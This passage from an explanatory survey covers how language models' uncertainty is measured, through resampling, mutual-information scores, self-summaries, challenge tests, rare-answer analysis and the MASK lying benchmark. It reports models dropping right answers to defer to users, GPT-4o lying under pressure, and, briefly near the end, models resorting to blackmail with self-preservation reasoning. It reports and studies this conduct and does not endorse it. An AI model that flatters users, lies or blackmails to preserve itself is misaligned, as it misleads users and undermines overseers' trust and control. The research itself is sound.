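*From Drift to Coherence*, presented at ICML in 2026, extends the test to long lists of answers. Its main experiments used two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The prompt for Llama contained a multiple-choice question and instructions to assign a probability to each option, then write 100 answers, one letter per line, drawing each independently from those probabilities. This procedure is called *predictive resampling*. Every answer stays in the context while the model computes the next one, and the researchers can read the probability of each letter directly.

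A model that followed these instructions perfectly would keep the same probabilities on every line. But on a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then leveled off. The early drift violates the martingale condition. The later stability is necessary for the condition, but the researchers point out that it does not prove the model meets it.

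The drift shrank when the prompt already contained a few "seed" answers, which the researchers collected by asking the model the question in the ordinary way. The seeds also affected how often Llama's preferred answer was right.

| Question set | Asked in the ordinary way | List without seeds | List with one seed | List with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 78.0% | 50.0% | 74.0% | 78.0% |
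| AI2-ARC (science) | 80.5% | 62.6% | 77.8% | 80.7% |
| TinyMMLU (mixed subjects) | 61.2% | 46.0% | 59.2% | 61.2% |

A likely explanation is that the unusual prompt disrupts the model's answers and the seeds bring back the ones it would normally give. The researchers instead suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot access immediately but reaches as the list grows. This is hard to accept because the model's true beliefs would then be much less accurate than its direct answers. Without seeds, the lists favored the right answer on only half of the CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78% when the model simply answered.

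The leveling off can also be explained without assuming the model has a belief. After 50 lines of mostly C with an occasional A, a good text predictor will predict a similar mixture for the next line, much as past draws from the urn determine the probabilities of later ones.

The researchers also trained the models to make their early predictions match their later ones, which greatly reduced the drift. With this training and five seeds, Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 0.067, compared with 0.107 when the untrained model answered normally. But seeds alone increased the gap from 0.127 to 0.197 even though they made the probabilities steadier, so stable probabilities can still be poor estimates of whether an answer is correct.

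*B-score* (2025) uses a related comparison to detect bias. An answer's score is its share of 30 separate runs minus its share of 30 turns in one conversation, where the model can see its earlier answers. If "yes" makes up 60% of the separate answers and 50% of those in the conversation, its score is 0.10. The method treats a high positive score as a sign that the model favors an answer unduly but corrects itself once it sees its history.

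If a model met the martingale condition from the first answer on, the two shares would be equal on average. A single conversation could still end far from 60%, as a single urn can. A user who asks the same question 30 times may also seem to want a different answer, so a change in the share isn't necessarily a correction.

### Ignorance or many right answers

A model's reaction to its earlier answers may also show whether they vary because it lacks knowledge or because it knows several right answers, a distinction semantic entropy can't make. In 2024 Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed *iterative prompting*, in which a researcher samples an answer, puts it in the prompt as a possible answer, and asks the question again. The more the new answers depend on the suggested one, the less knowledge the method attributes to the model. Kang and colleagues describe the resulting score as an estimate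 of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

The score is the *mutual information* between the answers. For two answers in a row, it is

$$I = \sum_{y_1, y_2} Q(y_1, y_2)\,\ln\frac{Q(y_1, y_2)}{Q(y_1)\,Q(y_2)}$$

Here $Q(y_1, y_2)$ is the probability that the model answers $y_1$ and then, with $y_1$ in the prompt, answers $y_2$. $Q(y_1)$ and $Q(y_2)$ are the overall probabilities of each answer in its position. If seeing $y_1$ has no effect on the second answer, the fraction is always 1 and the score is 0.

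The method assumes that right answers to the same question do not depend on each other, so any dependence between a model's answers must come from its lack of knowledge. If a model that can name many French cities is asked to "Name a city in France", the suggestion "Lyon" gives it no information about Paris. But a model that can only guess at the function of the STARD10 protein may treat a suggested function as a hint and repeat it.

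The table compares the two scores in some hypothetical cases.

| First answer | Second answer, with the first in the prompt | Semantic entropy of first answer (nats) | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 between "yes" and "no" | 60/40 regardless of the first | 0.67 | 0 |
| 60/40 between "yes" and "no" | 75% "yes" after "yes", 37.5% after "no" | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| 60/40 between "yes" and "no" | Always repeats the first | 0.67 | 0.67 |
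| Ten equally likely cities | Any of the ten, regardless of the first | 2.30 | 0 |
| Ten equally likely cities | Any of the ten except the first | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Mutual information correctly gives a lower score to the model that knows ten cities and ignores the suggestion than to the yes-or-no model that always repeats itself. Semantic entropy ranks them the other way around.

Mutual information can also mislead. A model that knows all ten cities but avoids repeating one scores 0.11, higher than the yes-or-no model that shifts to 75% or 37.5%. A model with a credence of 0.6 that rightly treats its own random answer as uninformative scores 0, as if it had full knowledge. The method therefore relies on ignorant models shifting toward the answer they are shown. How the prompt attributes that answer could matter a great deal, since Gemma's reaction to a visible answer depended on whose it was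 said to be.

The method needs only the model's text, so researchers can use it on models whose probabilities are private. With few samples, some combinations of answers don't appear, so the practical version of the formula adds small constants to account for them.

### Describing the spread in words

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) asked in *Self-reflective Uncertainties* whether models can describe their own answer distributions. For example, a model asked for the main city of France might answer that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse and Marseille are also possible.

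To score such summaries, the researchers developed a measure called *SelfReflect*. They hide one word of a newly sampled answer and have a second model predict it, once given the summary and once given 50 real samples. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the two sets of predictions should match. A lower score means a closer match. In 94% of test comparisons, a good summary scored better than one that left out some possibilities or details.

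The table gives scores for three of the models, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over three sets of factual questions.

| Model | One ordinary answer | Summary without samples | Summary after reasoning, without samples | Summary of 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

Without seeing samples of their own answers, these models described their answer distributions less faithfully than a single ordinary answer did. It is hard to improve on a single answer when all the samples agree, as Gemma's did on 71% of questions. Models trained to reason did no better. When the models could see 20 of their own answers, their summaries improved, and Qwen's were about as good as summaries that people wrote from its samples.

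These results are mainly evidence against models' ability to introspect. A credence can guide a model's answers and bets even if the model can't describe how often it would give each answer. As the previous section explained, the stated probabilities of capable models can still predict their decisions. Good summaries of 20 visible answers don't show self-knowledge either, since the model only has to read the answers.

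Some of the apparent failures may be accurate reports of doubt. On 36% of questions, Qwen's summaries after reasoning mentioned several possible answers although its samples all gave the same one. SelfReflect penalizes this, but an unsure model that always gives its best guess, as Horowitz recommends, would repeat one answer in every sample and mention the alternatives when asked to summarize. On one set of questions, the right answer appeared in 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning and 71.3% of ordinary answers, so some of the alternatives were worth mentioning. The summaries were also much longer, which gave them more chances to include the right answer.

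SelfReflect compares a summary with the model's answer distribution, so unless sampling faithfulness holds, it doesn't measure how well the model reports its credences. A model can therefore score poorly even when it honestly reports an uncertain belief.

### When a user challenges an answer

When a user challenges an answer, an unsure model should change its answer more readily than a confident one, but some models also change their answers because they defer to users, regardless of how confident the models are.

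*Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested four models on 200 math and reasoning questions. It followed each answer with "Are you sure?" in one conversation and "You are wrong!" in another. The table shows how many right answers each model replaced with wrong ones.

| Model | Right at first | Lost after "Are you sure?" | Lost after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 14 |
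| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 93 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 14 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than twice as many right answers after the mild question as after the flat contradiction, while Claude abandoned about ten times as many after the contradiction as after the question. The models' initial confidence can't explain this pattern, because both challenges followed the same answers. The models must have learned different ways of responding to a doubtful user. Reward training is a likely cause, since human raters sometimes prefer agreeable answers to correct ones.

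An answer can also change without any pressure. If a model with a 60/40 split answers the same question twice and can't see its first answer, the two answers will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A challenge test therefore needs a control in which the researcher asks again without objecting.

Another difficulty is that a user's objection may be real evidence, but "You are wrong!" doesn't show how reliable the user is. In another part of their study, Kumaran and colleagues solved this by telling the model how often an adviser was right. If an adviser who is right 70% of the time says "no", a credence of 0.6 in "yes" should fall to 0.39. If the adviser says "yes", it should rise to 0.78.

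When its own answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as Bayes' theorem requires, but only about 1.1 times as strongly to supporting advice. If these average ratios applied to the example, the model's credence would fall to 0.06 after a "no" and rise to 0.79 after a "yes". Since the adviser would say "no" 46% of the time, the average credence after advice would be about 0.46. Consulting the adviser would therefore make the model less confident on average, which violates the martingale condition.

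Even when the prompt described an adviser as no better than chance, the model switched to the adviser's answer more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 0.77. For an adviser who was right 70% of the time, the threshold was 0.96. An ideal believer would switch only when the adviser was more likely to be right than its own answer, so the thresholds should have been 0.5 and 0.7.

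The model still kept the answers it was surest of, so challenging a model's answers can reveal something about its doubt if each question gets the same objection. A researcher could test questions where the model's answers split 60/40 and others where they split 99/1, then subtract the rate at which answers change without an objection. If the objection makes the model change its answer much more often on the 60/40 questions, deference alone can't explain the difference. The comparison doesn't help with a model that changes its answer almost every time, because its response no longer depends on how sure it was.

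## What rare contradicting answers signify

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question 99 times and "no" once. This split looks far more settled than 60/40, but the single "no" could reflect either slight doubt or an accident of sampling. It could even be the right answer.

### What one "no" in a hundred establishes

If the true probability of "no" is 1%, the chance of at least one "no" in 100 samples is

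$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A model with a 1% chance of answering "no" would give 100 "yes" answers in a row more than a third of the time. A run of 100 "yes" answers is compatible with a true "no" rate of up to about 3%, because an answer with a 3% probability is missing from about 1 in 20 sets of 100 samples. One "no" in 100 is compatible with true rates from about 0.03% to 5.4%. A researcher who wants a 95% chance of seeing a rare answer needs about 300 samples if its probability is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%.

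The rate of contradicting answers also depends on the sampling temperature. Odds of 99 to 1 against a contradicting answer at temperature 1 become 9,801 to 1 at 0.5 and about 10 to 1 at 2.

Grading software can record a "no" when the model said "yes". If the software misreads one answer in 100, a model that always says "yes" will seem to contradict itself in about 63% of sets of 100 answers. So the first check is to read the contradicting answer in full.

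### Where a rare "no" can come from

If the "no" is real, it has several possible sources, and each predicts something that a researcher can look for.

| Explanation | What would support it |
|---|---|
| A small credence in "no" | On many questions with the same split, "no" is right about 1% of the time; the model states a probability of "yes" near 99%; rewording changes little |
| Leftover probability that training never removed | "No" is about equally common on similar questions whose answers the model clearly knows |
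| A stray token that later text rationalizes | The run turns toward "no" at one very improbable token, and truncation removes such runs |
| A different reading of the question | Wording that rules out the other reading removes the "no"; wording that requires it makes "no" common |
| Knowledge that seldom reaches the output | The model's internal numbers favor "no", or the model recognizes the contrary answer as right when shown it |

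Another clue is whether the rare answers converge on one value. Checking this requires an open question, such as "When did the bridge open?", because every contrary answer to "Did the bridge open in 1902?" is "no". If 990 of 1,000 sampled answers are 1902 and nine of the other ten are 1904, something specific is favoring 1904. If the other ten were all different years, they would look more like noise. Convergence doesn't show that 1904 is right, because the model may have learned a common mistake or confused the bridge with another one.

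### Low-probability tokens as modeling error

For several years, researchers mostly treated improbable tokens as mistakes. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced top-p sampling to cut off what it called the "unreliable tail" of the distribution. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offered an explanation of where this tail comes from. They treat a model's probability for a token $x$ as a mixture:

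$$P_{\text{model}}(x) = \lambda P_{\text{true}}(x) + (1-\lambda)Q(x)$$

$P_{\text{true}}$ is the distribution of human-written text, and $Q$ spreads probability almost evenly over the vocabulary. Log loss rewards this hedging, and the softmax can't produce an exact zero anyway.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that $\lambda$ might be at least 0.8. If the other 0.2 were spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, each would get 0.0004%. A "no" with a probability of 1% has 2,500 times as much, so on this account its probability doesn't come from that 0.2. The researchers criticize top-p for removing tokens this likely. For example, GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 96% after "My name", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other token, including "was". They proposed rules with much lower cutoffs, including one that keeps every token above a small fixed probability such as 0.03%.

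Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, did not assume that the leftover probability is spread evenly. Suppose a model gives every token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. The tokens that people might really write then get at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total, which leaves at most

$$1 - e^{-\delta}$$

for tokens whose true probability is zero. A cutoff at this value is certain to remove all of them, though it also removes some legitimate tokens.

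This guarantee is too weak to rule out leftover probability as the explanation for a 1% "no". It would apply only if the model never understated any token's true probability by more than about 1% of its value. If the model understated some probabilities by 10%, a single worthless token could have a probability of up to 10%. Hewitt and colleagues also assume that leftover probability is spread evenly, which is doubtful for a yes-or-no question because "no" fits the format much better than "triangle" does.

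Finlayson and colleagues also identify a source of error called the *softmax bottleneck*. A model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter list of numbers, so it can't set every logit independently. The bottleneck is a less likely source of a stray "no", because a model needs to vary only one combination of those numbers to separate "yes" from "no".

Even a token that people really do write need not be true, because a model that matches human text also reproduces a minority's mistakes.

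A later paper, *Sample Smart, Not Hard* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025), measured how often improbable tokens are right by comparing a small Qwen model's predictions with reference solutions. When the model gave its top token a probability above 80%, that token matched the reference 90.7% of the time and the second-ranked token 3.9%. Low-probability tokens are thus usually wrong, but their probabilities are still informative, because a token's chance of matching rose fairly steadily with its probability across all levels of confidence.

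On reasoning tasks, excluding low-probability tokens can help a weak model. When Li and colleagues removed every token with a probability below 5%, a model with half a billion weights improved from 38.6% to 46.7% on grade-school math, using a majority vote over 32 samples. But this exclusion, called truncation, can also remove ordinary human word choices along with errors. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) counts the words in human writing that a model could not choose under truncation.

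For a one-token answer, truncation shows little more than the token's probability. A "no" with a probability of 1% survives a fixed cutoff of 0.03% but not one of 5%, and top-p at 0.95 removes it. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) defines min-p as keeping tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's, and setting that fraction to 5% also removes the "no". Truncation is a more useful test when the model reasons before answering.

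### Finding where a run turns

A reasoning model can reach an answer that has a 1% probability through one improbable token or through several fairly ordinary ones. For example, four successive tokens with a probability of 32% each have a combined probability of about 1%. Excluding tokens with a probability below 5% would prevent the first kind of run but not the second.

A researcher can find out which kind of run produced a "no" by resampling its text from successive points, as in the experiment with GPT-3.5 described earlier, and tracking the share of continuations that end in "no". This share must rise from about 1% at the start to nearly 100% at the end, so the rise alone doesn't show which kind of run it was, but whether it happens in one step does help. If the probability of "no" is 1% before a token and $x$ after it, the token's probability can't exceed $0.01/x$, because the 1% is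 an average over all the tokens that could have come next. A token that takes "no" from 1% to 90% therefore has a probability of at most 1.1%. A rise from 1% to 4%, 16% and 64% can go through tokens with a probability of 25% each, which looks more like a line of argument that the model sometimes pursues.

This method needs many samples. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) resampled the reasoning of two models with 8 billion weights on 100 multiple-choice questions. With only 20 continuations per point, the share of each answer varied erratically from one point to the next. With hundreds, the shares were smooth except at a few points where they changed sharply. The differences between repeated estimates were about what chance would produce. If the true share of "no" at a point is 10%, a set of 30 continuations can easily contain from one to six "no" answers.

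The researchers also followed only alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5%. Such an analysis would miss a fork at a rarer token, so the search for one has to start from the unusual run itself.

Long answers give stray tokens many opportunities. If each of 200 steps has a 0.1% chance of producing a token that leads to the wrong answer, and the model corrects none of them, the share of derailed answers is

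$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

Current reasoning models correct most such errors. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted wrong steps, false facts, random characters and other disruptions into the reasoning of nine open-weight models. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "wait" or "let me check". Recovery was worse after early disruptions and in smaller models. Every model had originally solved all the test problems, so recovery may be rarer on harder questions. If a model corrected 95% of the stray tokens in the example, about 1% of its answers would still be wrong, enough to produce a 99/1 split without any uncertainty about the question.

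When a model answers before explaining, a chance answer can shape the explanation, because the model has to continue from whatever it has said. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 wrongly said that 9677 is not prime and then supported this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers presented such false claims separately, the model often recognized them as wrong. The initial mistakes in that study were common, but a rare "no" could lead to the same kind of rationalization. Bigelow and colleagues argued similarly in 2024 that a person who says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit the mistake, but a language model might.

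A model may argue in detail for "no" only because it has already given that answer, so the argument is weak evidence that the model had a reason for it. A researcher can check by asking the model about each of the argument's claims in a new conversation. If the model rejects them, it probably produced the argument to defend its earlier answer.

### Estimating rates too small to count

Counting becomes impractical for very rare answers. If the answer is one token and the model's probabilities are public, a researcher can read off the probability. For longer answers, the researcher can sample the rare event more often than it would normally occur and then correct for the oversampling, which is called *importance sampling*. For example, if a token has a probability of 0.1% and 27 of 30 continuations sampled after it end in "no", answers containing that token contribute about 0.09% to the total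 probability of "no" (0.001 × 0.9). Ordinary sampling would take about 1,100 runs on average to produce one such answer.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating output probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran about 4 billion random inputs through small transformers with one to four layers to find the true rates. Each method then estimated those rates from only about 65,000 runs. Importance sampling favored inputs more likely to produce the target token and gave their results proportionally less weight to correct for this. Other methods fitted a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolated to values too extreme to appear in the samples. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did best.

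Their models always chose the most probable token, so the rare outputs came from unusual prompts rather than random sampling. One "no" in 100 answers to a fixed prompt, by contrast, comes from sampling. If a model answers "no" only to a wording that almost nobody uses, repeating the usual prompt will never produce that answer.

### Right answers that almost never appear

Rarity doesn't show that a model has rejected an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They drew 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. They also trained a probe on other questions to judge from a model's internal numbers whether an answer was right.

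On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list and had the probe score every candidate. On 9% of all the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. Under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give that answer a probability below 1%, the figure was 7.2%.

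One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It gave "Volvo" 1.2%, and the full answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples. The probe still ranked "Volvo Buses" first and "Volvo" second. In 100 samples, a researcher would expect to see the correct answer "Volvo" about once.

Luck could explain some of these cases, because a random ranking puts the right answer above ten wrong ones one time in 11. But the probe also separated right answers from wrong ones better than any score based on the models' output probabilities, for all three models and all four types of question. Gekhman and colleagues call this *hidden knowledge*. A skeptic could say the probe shows only that the model contains the information, not that it uses it.

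In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (September 2026), Villuri, Shaik and Doboli found that much of the information apparently hidden behind models' yes-or-no answers was in their output probabilities. They gave models 1,200 logical conclusions and asked whether each followed from its premises. Half did, and the other half had a single change that made each one invalid. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, said "yes" to all 1,200 under greedy decoding, so it was right half the time.

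The model's *margin*, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. A probe on the model's internal numbers reached 0.964. The model was so biased toward "yes" that the margin was positive even for invalid conclusions. Raising the cutoff for a "yes" from 0 to 2.93 increased accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

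If "yes" and "no" share all the probability, a model with a margin of 2.93 at temperature 1 answers "no" about 5% of the time. For this model, a 90/10 split in favor of "yes" therefore suggested that the conclusion was invalid, while a 99/1 split still suggested that it was valid. To interpret a 1% "no", a researcher should compare it with the rate of "no" on similar questions whose answers are known. The strong lean toward "yes" had disappeared in the version with 4 billion weights, so this correction may matter less for larger models.

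Villuri and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the logits. Their result doesn't account for the Volvo case, however, because Gekhman and colleagues ranked answers to the same question against each other, and shifting every score by the same amount would leave that ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues may have found a badly placed cutoff between two available answers, and Gekhman and colleagues a different failure, in which the model hardly ever produces the right answer. Neither study tested a model with more than 9 billion weights, so both effects may differ in today's largest models.

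### Why one contrary answer is not a lie

A "no" that contradicts 99 "yes" answers can look like dishonesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from what the speaker believes and that the speaker intends others to accept as true. Testing for lies therefore requires first establishing what the speaker believes. Each of the benchmark's 1,500 examples includes a prompt that pressures the model to say something false. One makes the model the communications officer of a man accused of election fraud and tells it to protect his reputation.

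To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the same claim three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions. Another language model reads the replies and identifies which answer, if any, each one gives. If the replies are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief" and doesn't count anything the model says under pressure as a lie.

By default, Inspect Evals' *MASK*, a public version of the test, ignores vague replies to the indirect questions and rejects a belief only if a reply directly contradicts it. A stricter setting rejects the belief if any reply is vague.

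These checks are better at preventing false findings of lying for uncertain models than for nearly certain ones. Suppose pressure has no effect, so that a model gives each answer with the same probability on all five belief questions and the pressure prompt. The table shows how often the test would attribute a belief to the model and how often it would wrongly record a lie.

| Split | Credited with a belief | Recorded as lying in one pressured run | Recorded as lying in any of ten pressured runs |
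|---|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 95% | 1% | 9% |
| 60/40 | 9% | 4% | 9% |

The last column helps interpret a stricter score from Ren and colleagues, Lying@10, which runs each pressure prompt ten times and counts the model as lying if it lies even once. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, lied on 44.5% of the examples in a single run, and on 63.0% of them at least once in ten runs. If every example had the same 44.5% chance of producing a lie, the ten-run figure would be 99.7%. The lies must therefore have been concentrated on certain examples, and random variation between runs can't account for most of them.

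Lying@10 is a reasonable measure of reliability, since a false statement that appears in 1% of conversations would reach about 10,000 of a million users. It is less suited to judging what a model believes or intends, because it requires several consistent answers to establish a belief but only one contrary answer to establish a lie. Errors by the model that labels the replies add to the problem. In a check of 150 examples, its labels led to the same final result as human labels 86.4% of the time.

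A fairer comparison would run the neutral prompt as often as the pressure prompt. If the model answered "no" once in 100 runs of each, there would be no sign that pressure affects the answer. If "no" rose to 40 in 100 under pressure, chance could not explain the change, and a lie would be a serious possibility. The researcher would still have to rule out that the pressure prompt changed the model's belief. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent such a change by avoiding prompts that contain purported new evidence.

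Any motive that the reasoning in the rare run seems to reveal also needs testing. *Thought Branches* (2025) examined scenarios in which models resort to blackmail, sometimes after writing sentences about preserving themselves. Resampling the text without those sentences changed the models' decisions little. A sentence about hiding the truth before a rare "no" might likewise have had little effect on the answer.

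A single "no" is equally weak evidence that the model secretly believes "no". The Volvo case was convincing because a separate measurement supported the rare answer. Without similar evidence, such as the model betting on "no" or recognizing "no" as correct in a new conversation, the 99 "yes" answers are the better guide to what the model believes, if it believes anything about the question.
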